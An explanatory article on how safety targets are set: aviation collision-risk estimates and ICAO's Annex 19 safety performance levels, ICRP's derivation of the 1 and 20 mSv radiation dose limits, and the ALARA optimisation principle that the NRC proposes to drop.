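Withdrawing 1,000-foot separation would probably do little to reduce the total risk in the Pacific. Technical risk, which wider spacing reduces most directly, makes up about 1% of that total. An aircraft at the wrong level endangers traffic at that level whatever the spacing, and halving the number of levels would put more aircraft on each. In May 2026, an ICAO panel was considering extending 1,000-foot separation above 41,000 feet, which initial assessments found technically feasible.

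### How the estimate can go wrong

A few long events can dominate the operational risk. The 64-minute deviation was one of 147 in the combined Pacific area in 2025, but it made up a sixth of the total deviation time. According to ICAO, the layout of the routes limited its effect on the estimate, so the same fault on busier routes could have raised the estimate much more. Over China, 12 of the 16 minutes recorded in 2024 were in one month.

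With so few events, chance can change a result a lot from one year to the next, and China RMA's report gives no margin of error. That hardly matters for its estimate of 0.52, which is well below the target. But ICAO gives Japan's estimate for 2024 as 4.91, so close to the target that one or two more minutes flown at a wrong level might have pushed it over.

Under-reporting is harder to detect, because unreported deviations lower the estimated risk. In 2025 the agencies received one report of a height or horizontal deviation for every 4,349 flight hours in Indonesia, but only one for every 46,259 in South-East Asia. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in safety, but MAAR suspects that some events go unrecorded, after repeated monthly returns of zero from Delhi, Hanoi and four other centres over three years. It received no deviation reports from Myanmar for 2025 and has had no data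 from Afghanistan since August 2021. Reports are about six times as frequent in the Pacific as in South-East Asia, so some of the Pacific's apparent danger may come from better reporting.

How much this matters depends on how far the estimated risk is below the target. Chinese airspace would have exceeded the target in 2024 only if the true operational risk had been nearly twelve times the estimate. China and South Korea also check each other's reports, which their control centres at Shanghai and Incheon now exchange directly. In 2025 the centres confirmed 53 of the 73 reports that concerned reduced-separation levels. Reports used to go through the monitoring agencies, and the recordings had often expired before the other centre could check them.

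Unapproved aircraft are fewer, but their altimeter errors may be much larger. An operator declares approval by putting the letter W in the flight plan, and controllers may accept this without checking the agencies' registers. PARMO compared 96,318 flights from December 2025 with those registers and found 18 aircraft without a valid approval on record. Seven of these had approval or were on ferry or export flights, and flight plan errors accounted for another six, which left five. Yet the region's deviation statistics for 2025 contain no case of an unapproved aircraft receiving reduced separation. At a meeting in June 2026, the world's monitoring agencies could not agree on whether to count such flights as technical or operational risk.

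Interference with satellite navigation affects flights, and it can also corrupt the data that agencies use to find faulty altimeters, because many height measurements depend on satellite positioning. The European and North Atlantic agencies report increases in both jamming, which blocks the signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. The Asia-Pacific group adopted a separate category for interference events in July 2025 (ICAO, 2025). The region recorded no height deviations in that category in 2025, and the agencies have not yet decided which cases of interference to include in the risk estimate.

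## Why does ICAO also ask each state to set its own level of safety?

The collision target covers only a small part of the danger of flying, since mid-air collisions made up about 2% of the fatal accidents in EUROCONTROL's count. Aircraft also fly into high ground, run off runways or go out of control. How often they do so depends on terrain, weather, fleets and the quality of inspection, which differ between states. A country of short mountain airstrips has different problems from one with a single busy hub, and neither could work out what to fix from a worldwide accident rate.

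Since 2013 ICAO has therefore required each state to run a state safety programme and, within it, to set its own acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP), expressed through indicators and targets. From 26 November 2026, under ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), states will still have to choose and track indicators, but they will no longer have to declare any level acceptable.

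### From Annex 11 to Annex 19

ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention, most of which cover a single part of aviation. Its safety management rules developed piecemeal across several annexes. The oldest have applied since November 2001, according to the history in ICAO's *Standards and Recommended Practices*. Guidance attached to Annex 11, on air traffic services, dealt with an "acceptable level of safety". *Acceptable Level of Safety*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists two measures for expressing this level, safety performance indicators and safety performance targets.

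Two conferences of senior aviation officials, in 2006 and 2010, led ICAO to draft a single annex on safety management. The ICAO Council adopted Annex 19 in February 2013, and it became applicable on 14 November that year. The first edition mainly gathered existing provisions from six other annexes. The Council adopted a first amendment in 2016, which reorganised the duties of states into one chapter and became applicable in November 2019.

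A state safety programme is the set of laws, policies, processes and activities through which a state manages aviation safety. It has four components: policy and resources, risk management, assurance (checking that the controls work) and promotion. Airlines, airports and air traffic services run their own counterparts, called safety management systems.

Adding the word "performance" to "acceptable level of safety" changed what the level means. ICAO has defined safety performance as what a state or company achieves, as measured by its own indicators and targets. The level therefore depends on what the state has decided to measure, whereas an "acceptable level of safety" sounds like an amount of risk.

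### Indicators, alert levels and targets

*Guidance for Comprehensive Safety Performance Management in an SSP*, published by the Safety Management International Collaboration Group, a body of aviation regulators, describes a repeating cycle. A state first sets objectives for its most significant risks, then chooses indicators to monitor them, sets targets that would bring them within acceptable levels, and periodically reviews the results. It changes the indicators as old risks shrink and new ones appear.

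Fatal accidents are usually too rare to serve as an indicator, so states count more common events, such as runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle wrongly enters a runway's protected area.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a state records these rates of runway incursions per 100,000 flights over eight quarters: 5, 4, 7, 2, 4, 9, 5 and 4. The mean is 5, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures scatter around the mean, is 2. The state sets its alert level, the value that triggers an investigation, at two standard deviations above the mean:

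5 + 2 × 2 = 9

For the coming year, the state sets a target of 4.5, which is 10% below the mean. The rates in the next four quarters are 3, 2, 10 and 2. Their average is 4.25, so the state meets its target, which on its own would not reveal the high rate in the third quarter. That rate exceeded the alert level, so the authority has to find out what caused it.

A weakness of this method is that it gives states with more erratic records more lenient alert levels. A neighbouring state with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 would have to investigate once its rate passed 6, while the first state could wait until its rate passed 9.

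Most of the events happen at companies, so the state also needs their cooperation. ICAO's safety management manual, in an unedited version on the Uniting Aviation website, advises setting targets for each authority, sector and service provider, so that each knows what it is accountable for. ICAO has also recommended that each state ensure that service providers' own indicators and targets are acceptable to it. The amended annex appears to replace this with a looser recommendation that providers' measurements take account of the state's where appropriate.

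Tanzania has already begun the change. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's circular to the industry, *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* (2026), lists aligning companies' indicators with the state's among the main improvements. The existing national rules stay in force until the authority has rewritten them.

In Europe, states base their own levels partly on shared guidance. The Latvian Civil Aviation Agency, for example, takes account of "higher level strategic guidance" when it sets an acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) in its national safety plan. Under European Union law, that guidance includes a European plan, which specifies a level of safety performance that member states and the EU institutions aim to achieve together. Latvia supports the European plan's general goal of constant improvement as the industry grows, as an alternative to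 ICAO's aspiration of zero fatalities in commercial operations by 2030. A state can work towards the European goal every year, even after a fatal accident that would mean ICAO's goal had been missed.

According to SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels*, European states and air traffic service providers use a Europe-wide figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour when they define their own targets. ICAO's procedures for air traffic management allow a safety assessment to rely on operational judgement when an acceptable level cannot be expressed in numbers.

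### What ICAO's auditors check

ICAO audits states through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The auditors ask a standard set of questions about a state's oversight system, which ICAO divides into eight critical elements:

- primary aviation legislation
- specific operating regulations
- state system and functions
- qualified technical personnel
- technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information
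- licensing, certification, authorisation and approval
- surveillance
- resolution of safety issues

An auditor can check whether a state has an aviation law, enough trained inspectors and a procedure for following up their findings, but none of the eight elements is a level of risk. A state could do well on all eight and still have more accidents than its neighbour, or have no accidents and do badly because it had too few inspectors.

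This is a reasonable choice for an auditor. A small state may go many years without a fatal accident whether its oversight is good or bad, so its accident record is weak evidence of how good that oversight is. An auditor can verify within days that the state has no inspectors. But the audit cannot show whether the state chose the right indicators or set demanding targets. ICAO has written new audit questions on state safety programmes and safety management systems, and planned to test them in two audits in 2025.

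### Why states objected to the word "acceptable"

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, the European states and several others raised the difficulties in *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety Performance* (2018), a working paper for an ICAO conference that October. They thought the purpose of the level was clear enough, but in practice they could not tell how to decide whether a state had met it.

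The word "acceptable" implies that a state's performance as a whole must either pass or fail. The states gave the example of a country that has six indicators and misses the target for one. ICAO's guidance did not settle whether that country had failed, how many misses would count as failure if one was not enough, or whether some indicators should count for more than others. ICAO had meanwhile changed its definition of the ALoSP from the "minimum" level of performance to the level "agreed by State authorities", which gave even less help in deciding whether a state had passed.

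Some states avoided the problem by choosing a single indicator, such as the number of accidents or deaths. This created a political problem, because a government had to announce how many accidents it found acceptable. The collision target also implies that some accidents are acceptable, but it probably attracted less attention because it appears in technical guidance and is a rate per flight hour for one kind of accident, which is much harder to put in a headline than a minister's figure for deaths per year.

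Other states treated the acceptable level of safety as a process. Officials met periodically, reviewed all the indicators and whether earlier remedies had worked, and then made an overall judgment. The working paper conceded that such a state still could not say what its acceptable level was.

ICAO's *Report of Committee B to the Conference on Agenda Item 6* (2018) records that the conference agreed ICAO should review the concept. The committee still wanted the ICAO Council to explore using a target level of safety performance when drafting standards, and asked ICAO to support harmonised indicators.

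ICAO sent a proposal to states in April 2023. Eighty-three states, fewer than half of the membership, and eight international organisations replied. The Council adopted the amendment on 23 June 2025. ICAO now requires safety performance indicators in place of an acceptable level, with qualitative evidence where needed, and requires targets only "where appropriate".

The amendment appears to weaken the annex by allowing a state to have indicators without targets, but it also turns several recommendations into binding standards. States will have to direct their inspections towards the areas of greatest concern, periodically assess companies' safety management systems, and document how they manage risks at national level. These duties are easier to audit than an acceptable level was. ICAO expects states and industry to need two to five years to develop the necessary skills and find meaningful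 indicators supported by data. The annex's definition of safety still refers to risks controlled "to an acceptable level", but states no longer have to declare that level.

### What a state gains and loses by choosing for itself

A state can set its own level of safety to suit local traffic and resources. If it has frequent runway incursions and few inspectors, it can assign those inspectors to runways first, a decision that the world's average accident rate would not help it make. According to SKYbrary's *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (ALoSP)*, absolute safety is generally out of reach, and an organisation that puts too much of its resources into safety may be unable to change anything, while one that neglects safety may have an accident. The balance depends on what a country can afford and the kind of flying it has.

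Because each state chooses its own indicators and targets, the results are hard to compare. One state may count incursions per flight and another per airport, or they may define an incursion differently. A state may also choose indicators it expects to do well on, or set a target it has nearly reached already. Where indicators count reported events, a state may be tempted to discourage reporting, because its figures improve when fewer events are reported. Harmonised indicators would make comparison easier but would not fix under-reporting, which also distorts the collision estimates.

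These objections are serious if passengers or other governments treat the level as a guarantee, but they matter less if only the state's own managers rely on it. The ALoSP was always weak as a guarantee, because the same authority set the level, was responsible for meeting it and judged whether it had been met.

### When keeping the rules is not enough

Even honestly reported indicators have limits. CANSO, the Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation, represents the bodies that run air traffic control. In its *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), specialists from the Dutch, British, Canadian and American services and from MITRE, an American research organisation, criticise what they call compliance metrics. These count breaches of a rule, such as two aircraft coming closer than the required three or five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

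Counts of how often aircraft breach the minimum distance between them become less informative as breaches become rarer, and they describe events that have already happened. They also measure risk imprecisely. They include two aircraft that are just inside the minimum but flying apart, which are at little risk, and omit two that are still outside it but converging fast, even though their safety may depend on a controller noticing in time.

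CANSO proposes to supplement the counts with "time to conflict", which a computer calculates by projecting two aircraft's flight paths forward, assuming nobody intervenes. It uses position data that surveillance systems typically update every one to 12 seconds. The score rises as the aircraft get closer and as they approach each other faster, and falls if one turns away. The FAA, EUROCONTROL and the Dutch and British services have built such tools, which can flag thousands of encounters a day. Analysts can then study the riskiest 0.1% of operations and look for a common cause, such as a badly placed route.

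CANSO acknowledges most of the method's limits. The tools do not account for what pilots and controllers intend, and they assess aircraft only in pairs. Only an encounter's rank against others matters, not whether it scores 0.005 or 50. A state could therefore use the scores to find its worst hot spots, but not to show that its airspace meets the collision target. CANSO cites early research in which high-ranking encounters tended to match the results of fuller collision risk models, and calls for more research. It wants to keep the existing rules, partly because controllers can apply them easily while directing live traffic.

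Amendment 2 does not change the collision target, which remains in force. In 2026, ICAO's Asia-Pacific group still assessed the previous year's traffic against it. States cannot replace it with their own levels because it applies to shared airspace. A faulty hand-over between two countries' control centres adds to the region's collision risk even if both countries meet every target in their own safety programmes.

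## How were the radiation limits of 1 and 20 millisieverts derived?

Doctors and technicians who worked with X-rays and radium in the early twentieth century suffered burns, ulcers and anaemia. Such injuries appear only above a certain dose, so in the 1920s physicists began to look for a "tolerance dose" that a worker could receive day after day without visible harm. One early proposal set the monthly limit at a hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. In 1934 ICRP's forerunner recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgens (an older unit of X-ray exposure) a day. Over a working year this comes to roughly 500 mSv, about 25 times the present limit for workers.

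In the 1950s ICRP abandoned the idea of a tolerance dose and stopped treating any level above natural background as absolutely safe, because evidence had emerged of harm that takes years to appear. Radiologists died of leukaemia more often than other doctors. Leukaemia also rose among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a few years of the bombs, and other cancers followed later. A cell damaged by radiation may survive and become cancerous decades later, and nobody could find a dose too small to start this process. By 1958 ICRP had cut the workers' ceiling to an average of 50 mSv a year.

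A limit could then no longer separate safe doses from dangerous ones. ICRP had to decide how much risk was too much, which required an estimate of the risk per unit of dose.

### The risk per sievert

ICRP estimates risk with the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose free of risk:

extra lifetime risk = r × E

Here E is the effective dose in sieverts and r is the risk coefficient. If r is 5% per sievert, 100 mSv adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk.

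The assumption also makes the dose limits workable. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection* that effective dose depends on it, because doses from different sources and times can be added together only under a linear model. With a threshold, the harm from a dose would depend on what the person had already received, and a yearly total would mean much less.

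ICRP has revised the coefficient twice since 1977. These are its values in per cent per sievert:

| Recommendations | Fatal cancer | Total harm, workers | Total harm, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 (Publication 26) | 1.25 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1990 (Publication 60) | 4.0 for workers, 5.0 for everyone | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 2007 (Publication 103) | About 5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

ICRP calls total harm "detriment", though the 1977 figures included only fatal cancers and hereditary disease. The figures for workers are lower because the working population includes no children.

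The estimate of fatal cancer risk quadrupled between 1977 and 1990, mostly because of new findings on the atomic bomb survivors. Researchers had followed them for longer, more of them had reached the ages at which cancer is common, and physicists had recalculated the doses they received. The estimate of total harm fell in 2007, mainly because ICRP lowered its estimate of hereditary disease. ICRP found that its estimates of cancer risk had hardly changed since 1990.

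To derive its 2007 coefficients from the survivor data, ICRP estimated the extra lifetime cancer risk for each organ, separately for men and women, and adjusted it for low doses. It then averaged the results over seven Asian, European and American populations and weighted them by how often each cancer kills, how much illness it causes and how many years of life it takes.

The adjustment for low doses affects the limits most. ICRP assumes that a dose received slowly, or in small amounts, does about half as much harm per sievert as a large dose received at once. The limits therefore assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, but only about half as steeply as in the data from atomic bomb survivors.

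### Workers: from safe industries to a lifetime total

The limit of 50 mSv a year was already about twenty years old when ICRP reviewed it in 1977. ICRP compared the risk of fatal cancer with the rate of fatal accidents in industries known for good safety, which was at most about one death per 10,000 workers a year. A worker who received the full 50 mSv ran a risk of

0.05 × 1.25% = 6 in 10,000

for each year of exposure, which was six times the rate in safe industries. But most workers received far less than the limit. ICRP took their average dose to be a tenth of it or lower, and at 5 mSv the risk was 0.6 in 10,000. The comparison therefore justified the average radiation job, but not a career spent at the limit.

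It also left out non-fatal cancers. In a 1980 statement, ICRP explained that it had done this deliberately because the comparison was with deaths. It considered this cautious because safe industries have many more non-fatal injuries, relative to deaths, than radiation work has non-fatal effects. ICRP's *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1978) had called the coefficients "realistic estimates" and found no reason to change them.

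By 1990 the higher risk coefficient had undermined the comparison with safe industries. At 4% per sievert, the average worker's 5 mSv carried a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the death rate in those industries, and a dose at the 50 mSv limit carried a risk of 20 in 10,000. ICRP could have derived a new limit from the same comparison but chose a different method, partly because in a yearly death rate a fatal fall from a scaffold at 30 counts the same as a fatal cancer at 75.

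*Analysis of the Criteria Used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Schieber, Schneider and colleagues, 2005), a French review, lists the measures that ICRP weighed for its 1990 recommendations. They include the lifetime probability of dying from the exposure, the years lost if that happens, the average loss of life expectancy, and the rise in the death rate at each age. ICRP looked for the yearly dose above which the consequences "would be widely regarded as unacceptable", and no single measure determined that dose.

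The table below gives the simplest of these measures for someone exposed every year from age 18 to 65, calculated with the 1990 coefficient for fatal cancer in workers.

| Dose per year | Total over 47 years | Lifetime risk at 4% per sievert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.47 Sv | 1.9% |
| 20 mSv | 0.94 Sv | 3.8% |
| 30 mSv | 1.41 Sv | 5.6% |
| 50 mSv | 2.35 Sv | 9.4% |

ICRP's own figure for 50 mSv is a little over 8%, because it allows for people who die of something else first. ICRP also estimated that such a career would shorten life by 1.1 years on average, and judged that most people would find this excessive. It placed the edge of the tolerable at a total of about 1 Sv. Spread over a working life of 50 years, that gives

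1 Sv / 50 years = 20 mSv a year

The lifetime risk at that total is 4% counting only fatal cancers and 5.6% counting all the harm. Cool puts the risk at approximately 5% in *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher* (2012), an answer written for the American Health Physics Society.

ICRP cut the annual dose limit by a factof 2.5, from 50 to 20 mSv, but its estimate of the risk per sievert had risen by a factor of 3.2. By the 1990 estimate, a 47-year career at 20 mSv a year carried a 3.8% risk of fatal cancer, compared with the 2.9% estimated in 1977 for the same career at 50 mSv a year. Keeping the risk at 2.9% would have required a limit of about 16 mSv a year.

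The quoted reasoning doesn't explain why the boundary should be 1 Sv rather than 0.8 or 1.2, and 1 was probably chosen partly because it is a round number. As a rough check, a later ICRP report on volunteers in medical research describes risks of about one in a thousand as "verging on the unacceptable" if people run them repeatedly. A year at 20 mSv carries a slightly lower risk, 8 in 10,000.

ICRP averaged the yearly limit over five years because it thought a lifetime limit of 1 Sv would be too difficult to apply in practice. A worker who reaches the single-year maximum of 50 mSv can therefore receive only another 50 mSv over the remaining four years. A regulator that does not need this flexibility may use a limit of 20 mSv a year. The United States did not implement the 1990 recommendations because, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), it had just finished a long revision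 of its own rules.

In 2007 ICRP kept the limit at 20 mSv, although its estimate of the total harm to workers from a given dose had fallen by a quarter. Holding total harm constant would have raised the limit to about 27 mSv, but ICRP wanted to keep regulations stable where the science allowed it.

### The public: risk and natural background

In the 1980s, ICRP's rules allowed members of the public to receive up to 5 mSv in some years, provided their lifetime average stayed at or below 1 mSv a year. The 1990 recommendations made 1 mSv the annual limit, but still allowed a higher dose in special circumstances if the five-year average was no more than 1 mSv a year.

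The limit of 1 mSv a year came from the same kind of judgement as the limit for workers, applied to people exposed from birth. According to Cool, the calculations gave "no easy basis for a judgment". They suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv a year, yet even at 5 mSv a year the death rate at any given age changed very little. Risk alone could therefore have justified any limit from 1 mSv to perhaps several times that.

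The other argument was based on natural background radiation, which comes from rocks, cosmic rays and the body itself. Excluding radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, people receive about 1 mSv a year from natural sources, and at least twice as much at high altitude and in some geological areas. Someone who moves from the coast to the mountains may receive an extra 1 mSv a year, and hardly anyone considers this when choosing where to live. ICRP excluded radon because doses from it vary so much. Including it would have made the natural variation larger and could have supported a higher limit.

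One objection to the background argument is that a natural risk is not acceptable merely because it is natural. ICRP partly accepted this objection in 1990, when it wrote that a dose small compared with background does not justify the activity that causes it, but does mean that the exposed person's situation has not changed much.

The Health Council of the Netherlands makes a stronger version of ICRP's argument in *Principles of radiological protection* (1994), stating that large populations live with an extra 1 mSv a year without observable harm. This shows that the harm is small, but not that there is none. The earlier figure of 350 in 100,000 for 70 years at 1 mSv a year is 0.35%. In rich countries about a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, and differences in smoking and diet between regions would easily hide an increase of that size.

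ICRP did not derive the public limit by dividing the workers' limit by 20. It treats a pregnant worker's unborn child much like a member of the public, and advises that, once she has declared the pregnancy, the child should be unlikely to receive more than about 1 mSv before birth.

### A Dutch alternative that fixed the risk

The Dutch government tried to set the limit the other way round, by fixing a risk and calculating the dose from it. Its policy of 1990 allowed a risk of death of one in 100,000 a year from all regulated sources of radiation together, and one in a million from any single source. It had justified the smaller figure as 1% of the death rate among 12- to 16-year-olds, the age group least likely to die. With the coefficient of 2.5% per sievert that the government used, the dose for all sources together was

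0.00001 / 0.025 = 0.4 mSv a year

With ICRP's coefficient of 5% per sievert, a risk of one in 100,000 would have corresponded to 0.2 mSv, a fifth of ICRP's limit. In 1985 the government had noted that the same risk was in line with 1 mSv, because ICRP's coefficient for fatal cancer was then about 1% per sievert. The government's approach and ICRP's gave different limits after the coefficient rose and ICRP kept 1 mSv.

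In the Health Council's interpretation, ICRP needs to change a limit only if new evidence undermines the reasons for it, whereas a dose derived from a fixed risk should change automatically with the estimated risk per sievert. This did not happen in the Netherlands, where the Health Council recommended a coefficient of 4% to 7% per sievert in 1991 but the government kept 2.5% and left its doses unchanged.

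The Health Council also questioned the purpose of the Dutch policy, which was to protect people equally against radiation, chemicals and industrial accidents by setting the same permitted probability of death for each hazard. Equal probabilities of death do not give equal protection, because an explosion kills people of any age at once, whereas radiation makes cancer somewhat more likely, mostly in old age. Largely the same objection applies to ICRP's 1977 comparison with safe industries.

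### Measurement, modelling and judgement

ICRP has acknowledged since at least its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) that its system rests partly on value judgements. The table separates the main steps and shows how far each could change the limits. It uses the gray, the unit of absorbed energy, which equals one sievert for gamma rays.

| Step | Kind | What a different answer would do |
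|---|---|---|
| Cancer among bomb survivors rises roughly in line with dose, from 0.05–0.1 gray to a few gray | Measurement | Revised data helped to raise the coefficient between 1977 and 1990 |
| Small or slow doses do half as much harm per sievert | Modelling | Without the halving, the same lifetime risk would mean about 10 mSv a year for workers |
| The line continues down to zero dose | Modelling | With a threshold above 20 mSv a year, workers at the limit would run no added cancer risk |
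| One coefficient serves both sexes and many populations | Modelling, with a choice to average | A limit based on the most sensitive group would be lower |
| About 1 Sv over a career is the edge of the tolerable | Value judgement | A total of 0.5 Sv would give 10 mSv a year |
| Background without radon is about 1 mSv, and twice that in some places | Measurement | A wider natural range could support a higher public limit |
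| Natural variation is a fair yardstick for a risk that others impose | Value judgement | The Dutch rule gives 0.2 to 0.4 mSv a year |

### Is the risk at low doses overstated or understated?

The difficulty at low doses is one of numbers, as it was with collisions. Suppose researchers compare two equally large groups, one exposed and one not, and follow everyone until death. If a quarter of people die of cancer anyway, then to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase d at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

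n = 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2.9 / d²

people. At 5% per sievert, a dose of 1 Sv raises the risk by 0.05, and about 1,200 people per group are enough. At 100 mSv the study needs about 118,000 per group, and at 10 mSv nearly 12 million. With groups that large, a slight difference in smoking between them could produce a false effect or hide a real one. The evidence therefore becomes weak at about the doses that workers and the public actually receive.

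Some scientists think the linear model overstates the risk in this range. The French academies of sciences and of medicine argued in 2005 that at low doses the body repairs cell damage more effectively, or eliminates the damaged cells. If they are right, a career at 20 mSv a year may carry much less than a 4% risk, and some of the money spent on reducing small doses achieves nothing. The biology is plausible, but it does not by itself show that a threshold exists or where it would lie.

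Studies of nuclear workers suggest the opposite. INWORKS pools the records of more than 300,000 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, most of whom received small doses over many years. In its 2023 results, deaths from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia, rose by an estimated 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). When the researchers counted only doses below 0.1 gray, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled but became less certain. They lacked good data on smoking, but excluding lung cancer changed the results only modestly.

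These results are hardest to reconcile with the assumption that a dose received slowly does half the harm of the same dose received at once, because earlier INWORKS results had already put the risk per unit of dose close to that found in the bomb survivors. If ICRP dropped the halving, the coefficient for workers would be about 8% per sievert, and a career at 20 mSv a year would carry a risk of about 7.5%. That is close to the level that led ICRP to reject 50 mSv a year in 1990.

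Harrison and colleagues, who also wrote ICRP's recent report on dose quantities, defend the linear model as a prudent reading of the evidence. They cite a 2018 review by the American radiation protection council, which found no alternative more pragmatic or prudent for protection purposes. The Health Council of the Netherlands had earlier given a mathematical reason: everyone already receives a natural dose, most regulated exposures add only a moderate amount to it, and almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range of doses. This supports adding up small doses, but it doesn't establish how steep the line is in that range, which is what the two sides disagree about.

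ICRP's coefficient may also leave out some of the harm, because it covers only cancer and hereditary disease, and high doses damage the heart and blood vessels too. ICRP had assumed that this damage happened only at doses well above any worker's total. Harrison and colleagues report evidence for a threshold of about 0.5 gray, and note that the data could also fit a model with no threshold. A worker exposed evenly over the whole body at 20 mSv a year would reach 0.5 gray after 25 years. The same evidence suggests a similar threshold for cataracts, and ICRP has already lowered its separate limit for the lens of the eye for that reason.

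## If few people come near the dose limits, what keeps doses low?

Very few workers face the risks of a whole career at the dose limit. The United States still uses ICRP's older worker limit of 50 mSv a year, and American workers "rarely approach even small fractions of applicable dose limits", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material.

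Doses to the public are lower still. The US Environmental Protection Agency studied airborne releases from 412 licensed facilities. Releases from most of them exposed no one to more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 0.1 mSv, a tenth of the public limit.

The limits do constrain a few groups. Some maintenance jobs would take workers above 50 mSv, so the plant adds shielding or shares the work among more people. The public limit also constrains parents and spouses who look after patients treated with radioactive drugs. The NRC has exempted several hospitals from it so that these caregivers can receive 20 mSv.

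### How optimisation works in a plant

ICRP's system has three principles. Justification means that a decision to expose people to radiation must do more good than harm. Limitation is the principle behind the dose limits. Optimisation is the duty to keep doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. American regulators call optimisation ALARA.

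A planner first sets a dose constraint, a ceiling for one source or job that is lower than the dose limit. Since the limit covers a person's total exposure, no single source should account for all of it. The NRC's constraint on airborne releases from many of its licensees is 0.1 mSv a year, so someone living near several such sites would still be well below 1 mSv.

The planner then compares the remaining options by collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed. Ten people who each receive 2 mSv have a collective dose of 20 person-mSv. To compare doses with costs, the planner also needs a money value for each unit avoided. The NRC calculates it as

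value of avoiding one death × risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose

and arrives at $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. A rem is 10 mSv, so this is $520 per person-mSv. At a risk of 5% per sievert, it amounts to about $10 million for each death avoided.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 workers must replace valves beside a radioactive pipe, and that each would receive 6 mSv without further protection. The plant has set a constraint of 5 mSv per worker for the job, so it has to do something. It can add three measures, one after another:

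| Measure added | Extra cost | Dose per worker afterwards | Collective dose avoided | Cost per person-mSv avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead shielding | $15,000 | 3 mSv | 60 person-mSv | $250 |
| Rehearsal on a full-size model | $8,000 | 2 mSv | 20 person-mSv | $400 |
| Remote-controlled tool | $30,000 | 0.5 mSv | 30 person-mSv | $1,000 |

The shielding and the rehearsal each cost less than $520 per person-mSv avoided, so the plant pays for both. The tool costs nearly twice that, or about $20 million per death avoided, so the plant doesn't buy it and the dose stays at 2 mSv per worker.

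The planner has to judge each measure separately. Together, the three measures cost $53,000 and avoid 110 person-mSv. The average of $482 per person-mSv looks acceptable only because the cheap shielding offsets the expensive tool.

### Does the duty explain the low doses?

The valve crew's dose fell by two-thirds even though 6 mSv was already legal everywhere. The US limit is two and a half times ICRP's, yet most workers there are far below both, which also suggests that limits alone do not explain low doses. The NRC says that low doses generally result from practices based on ALARA, and this is fairly strong evidence because the NRC wants to abolish the ALARA requirement.

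Nuclear plant operators might continue the practices that keep doses low even without a legal duty. They may fear lawsuits from workers who develop cancer decades later. Lower radiation around equipment also lets each worker stay longer, which can shorten a shutdown during which the reactor earns nothing. Better tools and cleaner pipework would have reduced doses under almost any rules.

According to the NRC, the amount plants will pay to avoid a person-rem of dose varies widely but is generally well above the agency's own benchmark of $5,200. This suggests that plants are not trying only to satisfy the benchmark. The NRC attributes the higher spending to plants' uncertainty about how much reduction its inspectors will consider enough, but lawsuits and lost production could also explain it.

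Since 1991, American plants have also had a legal way to exceed the annual limit, the "planned special exposure", which allows a worker up to 100 mSv in one year. No plant has used it. The NRC attributes this to the paperwork, which includes reconstructing the worker's lifetime dose.

These causes are hard to separate by comparing countries, because regulators around the world have adopted ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). The practice of optimisation probably explains most of the gap between actual doses and the limit, and the legal duty to optimise is probably one of several reasons plants do it.

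### Does "reasonably achievable" have a floor?

The nuclear industry has long complained that ALARA is costly and uncertain, because under the linear no-threshold model every dose carries some risk, so there is always something left to reduce. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared it to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable", which could leave a driver unsure whether to go 50, 45 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the same outlet that the principle was a fair idea but people disagree about what is reasonable.

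When the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA in 2021, it explained that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC still considers that description correct, but it now says that in practice people came to expect plants to use any available means of reducing dose, whether or not it was worth the cost.

The complaint is therefore stronger against how inspectors and plants apply the principle than against the principle itself. A regulator could answer much of it by requiring its inspectors to use one money value per unit of dose, which in the valve example would settle the dispute at 2 mSv. The NRC considered only clarifying ALARA and concluded that this would not solve the problem for long. Yet its planned guidance accepts the same $5,200 per person-rem as a test of whether a measure is worthwhile.

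The NRC also expects modest savings of about $9.5 million a year for the industry from its whole package of changes, including the removal of ALARA. That figure leaves out effects the agency could not quantify. The largest of these may be on new reactors, whose designers must decide early how much shielding to build in.

### How the United States moved away from ICRP

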